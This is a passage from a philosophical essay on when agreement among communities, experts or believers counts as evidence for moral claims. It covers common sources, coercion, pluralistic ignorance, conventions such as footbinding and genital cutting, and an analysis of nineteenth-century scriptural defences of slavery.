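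Unanimity can even count against a claim. Suppose people tend to find moral truths for themselves, while moral errors usually need a persuasive teacher to spread them. If the chance of a common source is 5% when the claim is true and 15% when it is false, ten endorsements have a likelihood ratio of about 0.6. They make the claim less probable because they are mainly evidence of a common source, which is more likely when the claim is false.

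The assumption that we have heard from every community is easy to overlook. Suppose that, out of a hundred independent communities, about sixty would endorse the claim if it were true and about forty if it were false. An advocate could find ten that endorse it either way, so a list of ten is almost no evidence that the claim is true. When Sidgwick cited Clarke and Kant in support of his principles, readers needed to know how many philosophers disagreed.

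### When unanimity is a warning

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, studied the same effect in measurements and criminal trials. They imagine a Roman pot dug up in Britain, which was made either there or in Italy. A laboratory test for British clay gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, so it makes sense to repeat it. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element the test detects to their clay, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The first five positive results each make a British origin more likely. Each one after that makes it less likely, because an unbroken run of positives suggests that the pot came from one of those workshops, in which case the test can't show where it was made.

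They then apply this to police identity parades, using error rates from experiments in which people watched a staged crime. Witnesses picked out the real culprit 52% of the time and an innocent suspect about 13%. If one parade in ten thousand is run so badly that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not, then ten witnesses who all pick the same man are weaker evidence of his guilt than three. The ten communities show much the same pattern. With a 1% chance of a common source, the ratio peaks at about 6.5, when six communities have endorsed the claim and none has rejected it. After ten endorsements it is 2.9, lower than after three.

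Under ancient Jewish law, if all the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court, found a man guilty of a capital crime, they had to acquit him. On either of two explanations, their unanimity was a reason to doubt the process that produced it. Gunn and colleagues think their analysis gives the rule a sound basis, since 23 judges who all agree may well have been party to a biased proceeding. The Talmud gives a slightly different reason. Sentence had to wait until the next day in the hope that someone would find a new point in the defendant's favour, and presumably a court with no dissenter had nobody looking for one.

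If tests on the odd pots, where the process fails, are still slightly better than chance, the probability of the right answer climbs again after the dip and approaches certainty with enough tests. Likewise, communities heavily but not completely under one influence could in principle still provide strong evidence, but it would take a great many of them.

A well-known study found that about 97% of climate science papers that took a position on the question accepted that human activity is warming the planet. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén argues that this is probably stronger evidence for a layperson than 100% would have been. Experts might agree because of groupthink, meaning that once most of them had accepted a theory, virtually all the others adopted it without looking at the evidence. Groupthink would make unanimity likely and a persistent minority unlikely. In his example, we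 already know that at least 51 of a hundred experts accept the theory, and there is a 1% chance of groupthink. Without groupthink, each remaining expert accepts the theory with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. On these numbers, a majority of about 95 is the strongest evidence for the theory, and agreement among all hundred is about as strong as agreement among 86.

His formula has the same structure as the one for the ten communities. For his result to hold, roughly, near-unanimity must be more common relative to unanimity among honest experts judging a true theory than among experts engaged in groupthink. He also excludes questions that experts would hardly ever get wrong, such as whether the earth is round. Some moral questions may be like that. If ten communities were each 99% likely to see that torturing children for fun is wrong, they would all say so about 90% of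 the time even without a common source, so their unanimity would not be suspicious. Unanimity is suspicious on hard questions, where we would expect some honest judges to go wrong.

### Copied answers

Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, reaches similar conclusions without much mathematics. Suppose ten people do a difficult calculation and all get 138. Someone who has never seen the problem can reasonably believe the answer is 138. Kelly calls this an inference to the best explanation, since the agreement would be hard to explain if 138 were wrong. But suppose one person did the calculation and the other nine copied from him or from each other. The copying explains why they agree, whether or not 138 is correct. How many people agree then no longer matters, or as Kelly puts it, "the numbers drop out". We should trust 138 as much as we trust the one person who did the calculation.

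Agreement is usually weaker evidence in ethics than the arithmetic case suggests. A sum has countless wrong answers, so people who make mistakes independently will seldom make the same one. But the question whether something is permissible has only two answers, so everyone who gets it wrong agrees. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, gives an example closer to the arithmetic one, in which two independent witnesses tell the same unusual story, which would clear the defendant. Either story alone might sound made up, but two liars would be unlikely to invent the same one, so the testimonies together may provide more support than the sum of what each provides separately. Moral codes that matched in strange details would be impressive in the same way if we could rule out copying, but such matches can also be a sign of copying.

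On Kelly's account, a rival explanation can weaken the evidence before anyone has shown that the explanation is correct. In ethics and religion, the rival is often a debunking explanation, which explains why people hold a belief without requiring the belief to be true. If a plausible one is available, agreement supports the belief less, just as a 10% chance of a common source reduced 57.7 to 1.63. If historians could show that the ten communities had no contact and no common ancestor, their agreement would regain most of its lost value as evidence.

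His own subject is belief in God, and he thinks the best objection to treating the number of believers as evidence is that they did not come to believe independently, since most of them learned their religion from their parents. Nobody supposes that the case for Islam would be stronger if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high.

He offers two replies on the believers' behalf. First, some peoples who were fairly isolated from one another came to similar beliefs. Second, people who took a belief from a common source can later give it up, so the fact that so many keep it after living with it and thinking about it is some evidence for it. The second reply matters most for belief communities, whose members nearly always begin by being taught.

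Suppose ten communities received a teaching from one source, and each later reconsidered it independently. If communities keep a true teaching 90% of the time and a false one 80% of the time, each community that keeps it contributes a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8. Ten of them together contribute about 3.2, and multiplying by the source's own 1.5 gives about 4.9. This is more than the source provides alone, but far less than the 57.7 from ten independent communities. If communities keep false teachings as readily as true ones, persistence adds nothing, even if they sometimes change their minds. Kelly compares believers who never reflect to a boy who copies an answer early in an exam and hands in the same answer at the end. Persistence is also weak evidence where leaving is dangerous.

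### Gurus and their followers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how someone who knows nothing about a subject should choose between experts who disagree. He warned against simply counting them, because the experts on one side may all have trained under the same "guru". In *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, a plan for a research project on agreement, philosophers at Uppsala explain that followers who accept the guru's teaching mechanically add nothing, because any worry about the guru's reliability applies equally to them. The philosophers suggest that beliefs are independent to the extent that they are not open to the same worries. By that standard, two churches that read the same book but interpret it by quite different methods are partly independent.

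Some philosophers think followers' agreement can add something. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey made a more detailed objection in 2013, which Barnett illustrates with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad first checks her working, his agreement adds something because he might have caught a mistake. It also adds something if he doesn't check the answer but has satisfied himself that Beth is good at logic, because it gives us a second opinion of Beth. Lackey calls this kind of reliance autonomous. A follower who repeats the answer blindly adds nothing, but Lackey thinks this is because he is being irrational and so was never Beth's epistemic peer.

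Barnett accepts what Lackey says about checking but thinks we still need a rule about dependence. He asks how certain we could have been, in advance, that the second person would agree with the first. If agreement was certain, the two opinions count as one. If the second person might have found an error, the agreement counts as further evidence. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad catches half of her mistakes and always agrees when she is right. An answer they both give is then right ten times in eleven, or about 91% of the time, compared with 83% for Beth alone and 96% for two independent people of her ability who agree.

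This test also covers people who have never met. In another of his examples, millions of people judge the sex of a chick by the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. Even if each person discovered the method alone, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's verdict, because they were bound to agree. Communities that did not copy from one another may therefore still fail to provide independent evidence. If human beings share an inherited bias in favour of their own kin or tribe, isolated peoples could all reach the same mistaken verdict.

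Rivalry has the opposite effect. If two people are each right five times in six but seldom make the same mistakes, their agreement is stronger evidence than that of two independent people. If they never make the same mistake, their agreement guarantees that the answer is right. Barnett mentions contrarians and people with complementary skills as examples. Two sects that define themselves against each other may be a moral example, since if they agree on something anyway, neither can believe it just to oppose the other.

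### Readers of the same text

Members of a belief community may each study the same scripture carefully and reach their own conclusions without copying one another. Dietrich and List show that sharing a source in this way also limits what their agreement can prove. Jurors in a trial all see the same evidence, which is sometimes misleading. If the wind has blown an innocent man's hair to the crime scene, it will mislead the hundredth juror as much as the first. Dietrich and List therefore replace Condorcet's assumption with the weaker one that jurors are independent given the evidence, and that each is more likely than not to read it as an ideal observer would.

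As such a jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to read the evidence correctly, but the chance that its verdict is true approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose the evidence points the right way 90% of the time, for guilty and innocent defendants alike, and we start out thinking guilt and innocence equally likely. Then no vote, however large or lopsided, can make us more than 90% confident that the defendant is guilty. If the law requires 95% confidence, even a unanimous vote is not enough to convict.

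The same limit applies when the shared source is scripture rather than evidence, since adding readers doesn't make a text more reliable. The Jehovah's Witnesses' agreement about transfusions is therefore much better evidence of what their doctrine is than of whether transfusions are wrong. Readers who all want the same answer, as Furman's Baptists did, may also each be more likely to misread the text than to read it correctly. In that case, Condorcet's theorem implies that adding readers makes the majority more likely to be wrong about what the text says.

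### Agreement and dissent within a doctrine

Members of a belief community also agree because people tend to join when they share its beliefs and leave when they stop. If thirty people in a town think that eating meat is wrong and found a vegetarian society, the society will be unanimous from its first meeting. It would be just as unanimous if they were mistaken, so its unanimity has a likelihood ratio of 1. To learn anything from the founders, we would need to know how many of their neighbours had thought about the question and decided otherwise. It would be stronger evidence if the members of a chess club, who joined to play chess, all gave up meat after arguing about it for a year.

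A split in a community can also produce unanimity. If a church is evenly divided over a moral question and the two sides separate, the result is two unanimous churches, although nobody has changed their mind. To judge what a community's agreement is worth, it helps to know whether its members held the view before they joined or adopted it afterwards, and if afterwards, what persuaded them. Someone who has followed a movement for years may know this when outsiders do not, and can reasonably give its opinion more weight than they do on some questions and less on others.

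Because communities teach their doctrine and select for people who accept it, we can usually predict that a member will endorse it, so we learn little from his endorsement and may learn much more from his dissent. Suppose 98% of members endorse a teaching if it is true, and 96% endorse it if it is false. One member's endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.02, which moves even odds to 50.5%. One member's dissent has a ratio of 0.02/0.04, or 0.5, which moves even odds down to 33%. Barnett credits Katia Vavova with a similar point, that a dissenting opinion matters to the extent that it is surprising. But even surprising dissent has a ratio of 1 if it is equally common whether the teaching is true or false, as it would be if the dissenters were just people who had quarrelled with their minister.

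Anyone who treats agreement as evidence for a claim must also treat a lack of agreement as evidence against it. If agreement is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, a lack of agreement must be less likely when the claim is true, because the two probabilities add up to one in either case. A preacher who would have cited the agreement of all the churches as evidence for a claim must therefore accept their division as some evidence against it.

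Someone who would have cited consensus as evidence for a moral claim need not treat a lack of consensus as equally strong evidence against it. Before we hear the verdict, our confidence in the claim must equal the average of what it would be after each possible verdict, weighted by how likely each verdict is. A small, likely change in one direction therefore balances a large, unlikely change in the other. Communities that share a doctrine will probably agree, so their agreement should change our confidence less than their dissent would. Ten independent communities would rarely be unanimous, even about a true claim. Their unanimity would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 57.7, while learning only that they were not unanimous would multiply the odds by about 0.994. We would normally learn the count as well, and if only four of the ten endorsed the claim, that would multiply the odds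 by 0.44.

*The Wisdom of the Crowd* describes another way agreement and disagreement may differ. Suppose you study some weather data and become fairly confident that next year will be rainy. An expert tells you that the data justify exactly the confidence you have. You now have more reason to think you read the data well, but it would be a mistake to become more confident of rain. If the expert had said you had misread the data, you would have had to change your forecast. Similarly, when one member of a church confirms another's reading of a text they have both studied, the right response may be to leave one's confidence unchanged.

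### Adopting the majority's view

Kelly thinks that when most people disagree with you, their numbers can outweigh your expertise. Suppose two people estimate the proportion of black marbles in an urn. One has seen ten draws, seven of them black, and the other has seen six, two of them black. The first person's estimate is better informed, but they should still move towards the second's, because together they have seen nine black marbles in sixteen draws. Kelly also cites the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, in which contestants who polled the studio audience generally did much better than those who telephoned a knowledgeable friend. A community that ignores outsiders because they know its doctrine less well is making a mistake if the outsiders have some evidence of their own. They may well have some when the question is a moral one rather than one about what the doctrine teaches.

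Pettit disagrees, at least about some moral questions. Suppose you remember a car going through a red light, but most of the other bystanders, who saw it as well as you did, say the light was green. He thinks you should accept that it was green. Now suppose you believe that abortion is a grave wrong, and most people you consider as intelligent, informed and impartial as yourself believe it is not. Pettit stipulates that nobody has deferred to anyone else, so copying is not a problem, but he still thinks you should not change your mind just because you are outnumbered. This is because few of your other beliefs are connected to the one about the car, while your belief about abortion is connected to many others, about persons, killing and the body, and you cannot change it without affecting them.

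If you change only the one belief, it will clash with the rest. If you adopt the majority's view on everything, you may end up contradicting yourself, because majority views can be inconsistent even when each person's views are consistent. Suppose Anna and Ben think that farm animals suffer, and Ben and Carla think it is wrong to make animals suffer for food. Only Ben accepts both claims. The majority view is therefore that farm animals suffer, that making animals suffer for food is wrong, and that these two claims are not both true, which is inconsistent. If you instead defer on one question and then adjust your other beliefs to fit, your final view depends on which question happened to come up first.

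Deferring only to large majorities is safer. If at least 70% accept each of two claims, at least 40% must accept both, so at most 60% can deny the combination. A 70% threshold therefore prevents the contradiction of accepting both claims while denying their combination. A 60% threshold could allow it, and the threshold has to be higher when there are more connected questions.

This is a good argument against adopting majority opinions wholesale, but it does not show that they are not evidence. Pettit assumes that you must either believe a claim or disbelieve it, and the contradiction disappears if we allow degrees of confidence. Someone could consistently be 65% confident that farm animals suffer, 65% confident that making them suffer for food is wrong, and 40% confident that both are true. In *No Testimonial Route to Consensus* (2006), Pettit goes further and denies that finding ourselves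 in the majority should strengthen our belief, even where Condorcet's theorem applies. That seems too strong. If the theorem's conditions hold, learning that others agree makes the claim more probable, and the person who opposes abortion should be somewhat less confident after learning that most of her peers disagree, even if she still believes it is wrong.

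## Coerced agreement, excluded people and hidden dissent

The calculations so far assume that communities believe the claims they endorse. But a community can adopt a position that few of its members hold, and members who disagree may have good reason to keep quiet.

*When is consensus knowledge based?*, by Miller, follows the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's view that a group believes something, roughly, when its members have agreed to let it stand as the group's position. They must defend it when they speak for the group, but they need not believe it themselves. In 1956 leading American geneticists drafted a National Academy of Sciences report on the effects of atomic radiation. The report hid their major disagreements about how much radiation was safe. They worried that physicists would take over the subject if geneticists did not appear united, and they thought the public coped badly with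 uncertainty. A synod that votes on a statement about marriage may have similar reasons to hide its disagreements.

### Tucker's conditions

Tucker (2004), in *Consensus and Historiographic Knowledge*, argues that agreement among historians indicates knowledge when the group is uncoerced, heterogeneous and sufficiently large. As in a controlled experiment, the aim is to rule out other causes of the result. Tucker did not offer this as a test of moral agreement. A review of his book *Our Knowledge of the Past* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his complaint that too many philosophies of history "confuse questions of knowledge with questions of value". The conditions are still useful in ethics, with some adjustment.

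The standard example of coercion is Soviet biology, where scientists who did not support Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation risked the Gulag. Agreement among Soviet biologists was no evidence for the theory, since they would have professed it whether or not it was true. Coerced moral agreement isn't evidence either, but freedom from coercion is harder to find in ethics. Astronomers can reach agreement without threatening anyone, but people who think cruelty is wrong will usually also think badly of anyone who defends it. Moral consensus therefore comes with some pressure to conform, even when it is correct. The consensus stops being evidence if that pressure is strong enough to produce it alone.

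Godfrey (2025), in *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, quotes Goldman's list of ways to produce a worthless consensus, which includes brainwashing and control of the sources of information as well as the rack and the stake. Threats produce insincere agreement, while brainwashing and control of information produce sincere agreement that would have formed whether or not the claim was true. So showing that the members of a community mean what they say does not show that their consensus is free.

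Pressure to conform can remove most of the evidential value of professed agreement without silencing every dissenter. Suppose 60% of a community's members privately accept a teaching if it is true and 40% if it is false, and 95% of those who reject it pretend to accept it. Then 98% will profess the teaching if it is true and 97% if it is false. One member's professed acceptance has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, compared with 1.5 if everyone spoke freely. One member's open dissent still has a ratio of 0.02/0.03, or about 0.67, the same as without pressure, because the pressure reduces open dissent by the same proportion whether the teaching is true or false.

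Tucker also looks at how varied the dissenters are. People of many faiths and of none accept Darwinian evolution, while the creationists who reject it are all biblical fundamentalists, so a shared bias best explains their dissent. This part of the test could give badly wrong results in ethics. If only the people harmed by a practice object to it, they will look like a narrow group with an obvious motive, and a slaveholding society could dismiss slaves' objections as bias. But slaves also share knowledge of what slavery is like, which is a reason to listen to them. The creationists' common background gives them no comparable knowledge of biology.

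Tucker thinks a group's size matters because members of a small group can have hidden ties. He imagines four scientists who agree but turn out to be a professor, her assistant, her former student and a junior colleague who needs her vote to get tenure. He thinks a few hundred people are usually a large enough group if they work in different places, institutions and professions. Many churches have far more members than that, but they all belong to the same institution, so their number is much less reassuring.

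### Miller's conditions

Miller doubts that Tucker's conditions are sufficient, because different biases can push different people towards the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, there was a scientific consensus that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria cause ulcers, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies stood to earn more from antacids that patients took for years than from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to persuade his colleagues that they were wrong. Different biases can also lead people to the same moral error. Employers might favour child labour because it is cheap, poor parents because they need the income, and clergy because they think idleness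 leads to sin.

Miller proposes three conditions that a consensus can meet to varying degrees: social calibration, apparent consilience of evidence, and social diversity.

Social calibration means that the parties share standards of evidence and basic terms for describing the subject. Physicists who disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality still use the same mathematics, so they all accept the same definite theory. Parties to a moral agreement often share nothing comparable. Miller cites an analysis which found that parties at the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo agreed on a text by leaving terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation, which allowed them to act as if they agreed. Within a belief community, a legal code or a catechism may fix the meaning of moral terms fairly well, but different communities rarely share one.

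A consensus has apparent consilience when it rests on varied kinds of evidence that seem to agree, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. Toxicologists who test a chemical on animals and epidemiologists who study human populations use different methods, so their agreement is significant. It is less clear what counts as different methods in ethics. Perhaps general principles, reactions to particular cases and reports from people who have lived under a practice are different enough. The rule against suppressing evidence is easier to apply, since a community plainly breaks it by forbidding people to describe what a practice did to them.

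A consensus is socially diverse when its members differ in sex, politics, financial ties and other respects that might affect their judgement. Miller imagines a consensus, supported by several kinds of study, that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. It then emerges that tobacco companies helped to pay for all the studies. The evidence is still varied, but the companies' influence now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. Social diversity probably matters even more in ethics, because few people have a stake in the mass of the electron, but nearly everyone gains or loses from moral rules.

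It is hard for a moral consensus to be both calibrated and diverse. The members of one church share standards but are not very diverse, and including the world's other religions would add diversity but leave few shared standards.

### Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's view because of how others would react to the real one. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) cites his work on the late Soviet Union, where many people opposed the regime but believed that others supported it.

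Suppose ten members of a church privately reject a teaching. One would say so if one other person had spoken, another if two had, and so on up to the last, who would wait for ten. None of them will speak first, so the church looks unanimous. Then a visitor criticizes the teaching in public, and all ten members speak up in turn. An observer would have reported a consensus the day before, even though none of the ten has changed their mind since.

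Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately hold one opinion, wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one, and therefore act against their own view. In 1968, for example, most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. Preference falsification often causes it, but silence can too, if people guess each other's opinions from what everyone does.

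Preference falsification makes a person's statements about his own views unreliable. Under pluralistic ignorance, even an honest person may misjudge other people's views, so an anthropologist who asks a villager what people there think of a custom may get a sincere answer that is wrong.

### Saudi men's views of women working

Bursztyn and colleagues looked for pluralistic ignorance among Saudi husbands. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 from neighbourhoods in Riyadh and brought them together in sessions of 30, where the average man knew 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then rewarded the men for guessing accurately how many others in their session had agreed. About three quarters guessed too low.

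The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. At the end, each man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a mobile service that matches Saudi women with jobs. About 32% of the men who had heard the true number chose the job service, compared with 23% of the others. The increase came from men who had underestimated support. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives, and about 6% had been to an interview, compared with 1%. The study was too small to show whether more of the informed men's wives had found work.

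The men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, so Bursztyn and colleagues checked this in a national survey of about 1,500 married men. When they asked directly, 82% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. With other respondents they used a list experiment, which hides each person's answer. Some people see a list of policies and report only how many they support, and others do the same with the sensitive item added to the list. If the average rises from 2 to 2.8, about 80% of people support the added item. The list experiment put support at 80%, so the men seem to have answered the direct question honestly.

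Only 4% of the men in the national survey had a wife working outside the home, so anyone who judged these men's opinions by their households would have been badly wrong. Men who rarely discussed the subject misjudged other men's views far more than men who often did, so most of the error may have come from silence.

The hidden agreement is also fairly shallow. About two thirds of the informed men took the gift card, and a man can think that women should be allowed to work and still prefer that his wife stay at home. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the finding that people underestimate support for women working, but found a markedly different pattern on questions about how women's work affects the family.

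### Female genital cutting and footbinding

Female genital cutting is the removal of some or all of a girl's external genitals, or other injury to them, for non-medical reasons. UNICEF's *Over 230 million girls and women worldwide have undergone female genital mutilation* reports that at least 90% of girls and women in Somalia, Guinea and Djibouti have undergone it. Such high rates make it natural to infer that people there agree that cutting is right.

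Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, gave a different explanation. Infibulation is a severe form of cutting that narrows the vaginal opening, and footbinding was the Chinese custom of wrapping girls' feet tightly to keep them small. Mackie argued that both are conventions, which each family follows because the others do. Suppose men in a district marry only women who have been cut. Every family there would rather not cut its daughters, but wants even more for them to marry. A family that stops alone ruins its daughters' chances of marrying, so none does. If all the families stopped together, the girls could marry just as well, and no family would have a reason to start again. Parents may therefore keep up the practice for generations without thinking it good. "They do it because they love their daughters," Mackie said in UC San Diego's *It Takes a Village or 10*.

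He also described belief traps, beliefs that people dare not test. Parents who think an uncut girl's first baby will die have no wish to find out if they are right. Their belief is sincere, but they would hold it whether or not it was true, so their agreement with their neighbours adds no evidence for it.

Footbinding lasted about a thousand years and ended within a generation. Big Think's *How to Change Society* reports Mackie's example of families south of Beijing, where 99% of the women born before 1890 had bound feet and none of those born after 1919 did. Reformers had formed associations of parents who pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, so members' daughters could still find husbands if their feet were unbound. In the 1990s, villagers in Senegal who had not heard of Mackie's theory began making similar pledges about female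 genital cutting. The speed of the change in China suggests that many families had not valued footbinding for its own sake. But the reformers also ran an education campaign, so some parents may have believed in the custom until the reformers changed their minds.

Mackie's account can be tested. If families cut their daughters because other families do, communities should settle into a state where almost all families cut or almost none do. If many families who cut live beside families who do not, that suggests that families' own values matter more than his account allows. But a convention could also produce mixed communities if families differ widely in how many others must stop before they will.

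If Mackie is right, cutting can be nearly universal where few people approve of it, so its prevalence is weak evidence of what people believe. If families mostly follow their own values instead, near-universal cutting would be some evidence of real agreement.

Surveys give more direct evidence of opinion. In UNICEF's *Over four million girls still at risk of female genital mutilation* (2026), the heads of six UN bodies stated in February 2026 that nearly two thirds of the population in countries where cutting is prevalent want it to end. UNICEF's data page puts the number at 400 million people in Africa and the Middle East, and finds high levels of opposition in many countries even among women who have undergone it. UN News' *Majority oppose female genital mutilation in countries where practice persists* (2016) gave about the same proportion ten years earlier. There are also signs of pluralistic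 ignorance. UN News' *Despite overwhelming opposition, millions of girls at risk of genital mutilation* describes a UNICEF report on 29 countries that found a gap between people's own views and their sense of social obligation, made worse by a lack of open discussion. According to The Communication Initiative, girls and women tend to underestimate how many boys and men want cutting to end.

These figures may exaggerate opposition in the communities that practise cutting, because they cover whole countries, where many people belong to groups that do not cut. People may also falsify their preferences in the opposite direction, telling an interviewer that they oppose a practice their government has banned. UNICEF warns that women may hide having been cut for this reason, and they could hide their approval of it too. A list experiment like the Saudi one would help to measure this effect. Someone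 may also want the practice to end because it is dangerous or illegal, without thinking that their parents did wrong.

Some people do support cutting. The Gambia banned it in 2015, but Pousadela (2026), in *Female Genital Mutilation*, reports that the country's Supreme Court is now considering a request to strike down the ban, the second attempt in two years to make the practice legal again. The evidence supports the conclusion that opinion is divided in many practising communities and that the practice hides the division, but not the stronger claim that these communities secretly agree that cutting is wrong. Where opinion is divided, nobody can cite a consensus as evidence that cutting is permissible or as proof that whole peoples can be blind to an obvious wrong.

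### People nobody asked

Suppose all the landowners in a village sincerely agree, without being threatened, that tenants owe them unpaid work at harvest time. They would probably have agreed whether or not the tenants owed them anything, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence for the claim. If the tenants, who lose by the rule, freely agreed as well, that would be much better evidence, because the landowners' interest could not explain the tenants' agreement.

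Leaving out the people a practice burdens removes the most likely dissenters. It also removes information, even if nobody meant to silence anyone, since the tenants know things about harvest labour that the landowners have never had to notice. Miller mentions research arguing that biologists long overlooked the egg's active role in fertilization because they thought of the egg as a passive female and the sperm as an active male. He accepts that sciences which excluded women still produced good theories, but thinks their agreement was weaker evidence than people supposed. Furman's convention has the same defect in a more serious form because it left out enslaved Baptists, the people whom the question most concerned.

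A good consensus doesn't need impartial members if it includes people whose interests conflict. So it can include those who bear the burden, even though they are biased too. We would not reject the rule against theft because burglars had no say in it. But burglars also object when someone robs them, so we can include them without losing the agreement that theft is wrong.

Sometimes we cannot ask the people who matter most. Many of the girls at risk of genital cutting are under five, and victims of infanticide or human sacrifice cannot be asked afterwards. Women who were cut as children can describe what it was like, but they are not ideal witnesses, because those who had their own daughters cut have a strong reason to believe it was right. If such women say they approve of the practice, they have not been excluded, but they may not have formed that view freely.

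### Whether every consensus can be dismissed as coerced

These points risk discrediting every moral consensus, because every community disapproves of people who reject its morality and leaves someone out. A critic could dismiss any agreement he dislikes by saying that dissenters are afraid to speak, and take their silence as further proof. Someone who defended slavery today would lose friends and perhaps a job, but it would be silly to conclude that most people secretly approve of it.

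The mathematics partly supports the critic. The independent endorsements of the ten communities in the previous section had a combined likelihood ratio of 57.7. If there is a 10% chance that pressure would have made all ten endorse the claim regardless of what their members thought, the ratio falls to about 1.05. A 10% chance of a common source reduced it only to 1.63, because a common source is still somewhat reliable, while coerced agreement provides no information.

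We can test whether agreement is coerced. If it is, people should answer differently when nobody can identify them, or behave differently when nobody is watching. Emigrants should abandon the view soon after they leave, and support should collapse when the penalties end. If the agreement is real, these things mostly should not happen. The Saudi list experiment was a test of this kind, and it showed that the men were not hiding their opinions from the researchers.

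Agreement that passes such tests regains much of its lost value as evidence. Suppose a test has a 95% chance of indicating sincerity if the ten communities are free and a 5% chance if they are coerced. One favourable result raises the likelihood ratio of their agreement from 1.05 to about 2, and a second, independent one raises it to about 15. An accusation of coercion is therefore a good reason to run these tests, but it loses most of its force if they show no sign of pressure.

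Anonymous surveys cannot show whether sincere beliefs come from censorship or indoctrination, so it helps to know how the community treats criticism. The philosopher Helen Longino, whose account Miller summarizes, requires a community to have public places for criticism, respond to that criticism, share standards for judging it, and let people take part based only on ability and expertise. Goldman objects that these requirements, read generously, would admit creationists who have their own journals and, read strictly, would exclude biologists who ignore creationists. The requirement of ability and expertise also needs changing in ethics, because a tenant who has done the harvest work should have a say without any other qualification. Even so, it counts in favour of a consensus if members have heard the best objections from people who believe them and have been free to change their minds.

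## Christians who defended slavery and Christians who condemned it

In the thirty years before the American Civil War, almost every white church in the South agreed that a Christian could own slaves. Members of these churches all drew on the Bible, dissenters suffered for their views, and enslaved people had no say. But Christians elsewhere, often in the same denominations, read the same Bible and condemned slavery. Comparing the two groups helps show what led each to its verdict.

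### The proslavery argument from scripture

Thornton Stringfellow, a Baptist pastor in Virginia, published *A Brief Examination of Scripture Testimony on the Institution of Slavery* in 1841. According to Daly's *Proslavery Writing*, he was the best-selling proslavery author of the era. Stringfellow defined a slave as a person whom someone else owns "as property", without the slave's consent, and may buy and sell along with any children. His standard for judging slavery was that an act is sinful only if the Bible makes it so, through a prohibition, a moral principle or the example of inspired men.

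Stringfellow began with the patriarchs. Abraham, whom the Bible holds up as a model of faith, could arm 318 men born in his household, whom Stringfellow took to be slaves. God told Abraham to circumcise the servants he had bought. When the slave Hagar ran away from harsh treatment by Abraham's wife Sarah, an angel told her to go back and submit. Stringfellow thought that if God abhorred slavery, one would expect him to condemn it here.

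He next cited the law of Moses, using both the passage in Leviticus that Furman had cited and Exodus 21, which punishes a master who beats a slave to death, but not if the slave survives for a day or two, "for he is his money". He added that God sent prophets to rebuke Israel over some 1,500 years, and that none of them objected to owning foreigners. Jeremiah condemned the people only for making permanent slaves of fellow Hebrews, which the law forbade.

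Stringfellow pointed out that Jesus never prohibited slavery, although it existed throughout the Roman world. Abolitionists answered that the golden rule would end it. Stringfellow replied that the golden rule means the same as "love thy neighbour as thyself", which comes from Leviticus, part of the same law that permits slavery. He reasoned that God gave both the command and the permission, so they must be consistent, and that Jesus had therefore added no new principle that could abolish slavery. He also argued that if the golden rule did abolish slavery, it would abolish every other inequality too, including a husband's authority over his wife. He expected his readers to find that consequence absurd, but many Christians today would accept it.

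Paul's letters tell slaves to obey their masters and masters to treat their slaves fairly. The first letter to Timothy says that slaves with Christian masters should serve them all the more willingly, because the master is a fellow believer. Stringfellow thought this settled the question, since a church that contained both a master and his slave was the obvious place to command emancipation, and the letter does not command it. The letter adds that anyone who teaches otherwise rejects the words of Jesus, so Stringfellow concluded that Jesus had not been silent on slavery.

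The lack of a prohibition is strong evidence that Jesus and the apostles approved of slavery only if they would probably have condemned it openly had they thought it wrong. Stringfellow himself gave a reason to doubt that they would have. If Christian slaves had defied their masters, he wrote, Rome would have waged "a war of extermination" against those who spread the gospel. If he was right, we should expect much the same silence whether or not the apostles approved of slavery. For a similar reason, their instructions to slaves are weak evidence of approval. The first letter of Peter tells slaves to submit even to harsh masters, and readers don't generally infer from this that harshness is right.

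The Old Testament laws support a defender of slavery better than the New Testament does, because fear of the Roman army can't explain why they allowed it. An opponent could still cite Matthew 19, where Jesus says that Moses allowed divorce because people's hearts were hard. On that reading, the law can permit things that fall short of what God wants.

### Thornwell's different defence

James Henley Thornwell, the South's leading Presbyterian theologian, preached *The Rights and the Duties of Masters* in Charleston in 1850, at the dedication of a church for black worshippers. He insisted that they were his brothers, of one blood with him. Critics such as the Boston Unitarian William Ellery Channing said that slavery turns a person into a thing. Thornwell replied that this is impossible, because nobody can own another person's conscience or will, and that Paul addresses slaves as people with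 duties. He argued that a master owns only a right to the slave's labour, and that a slave differs from a hired worker only in working under a command instead of a contract.

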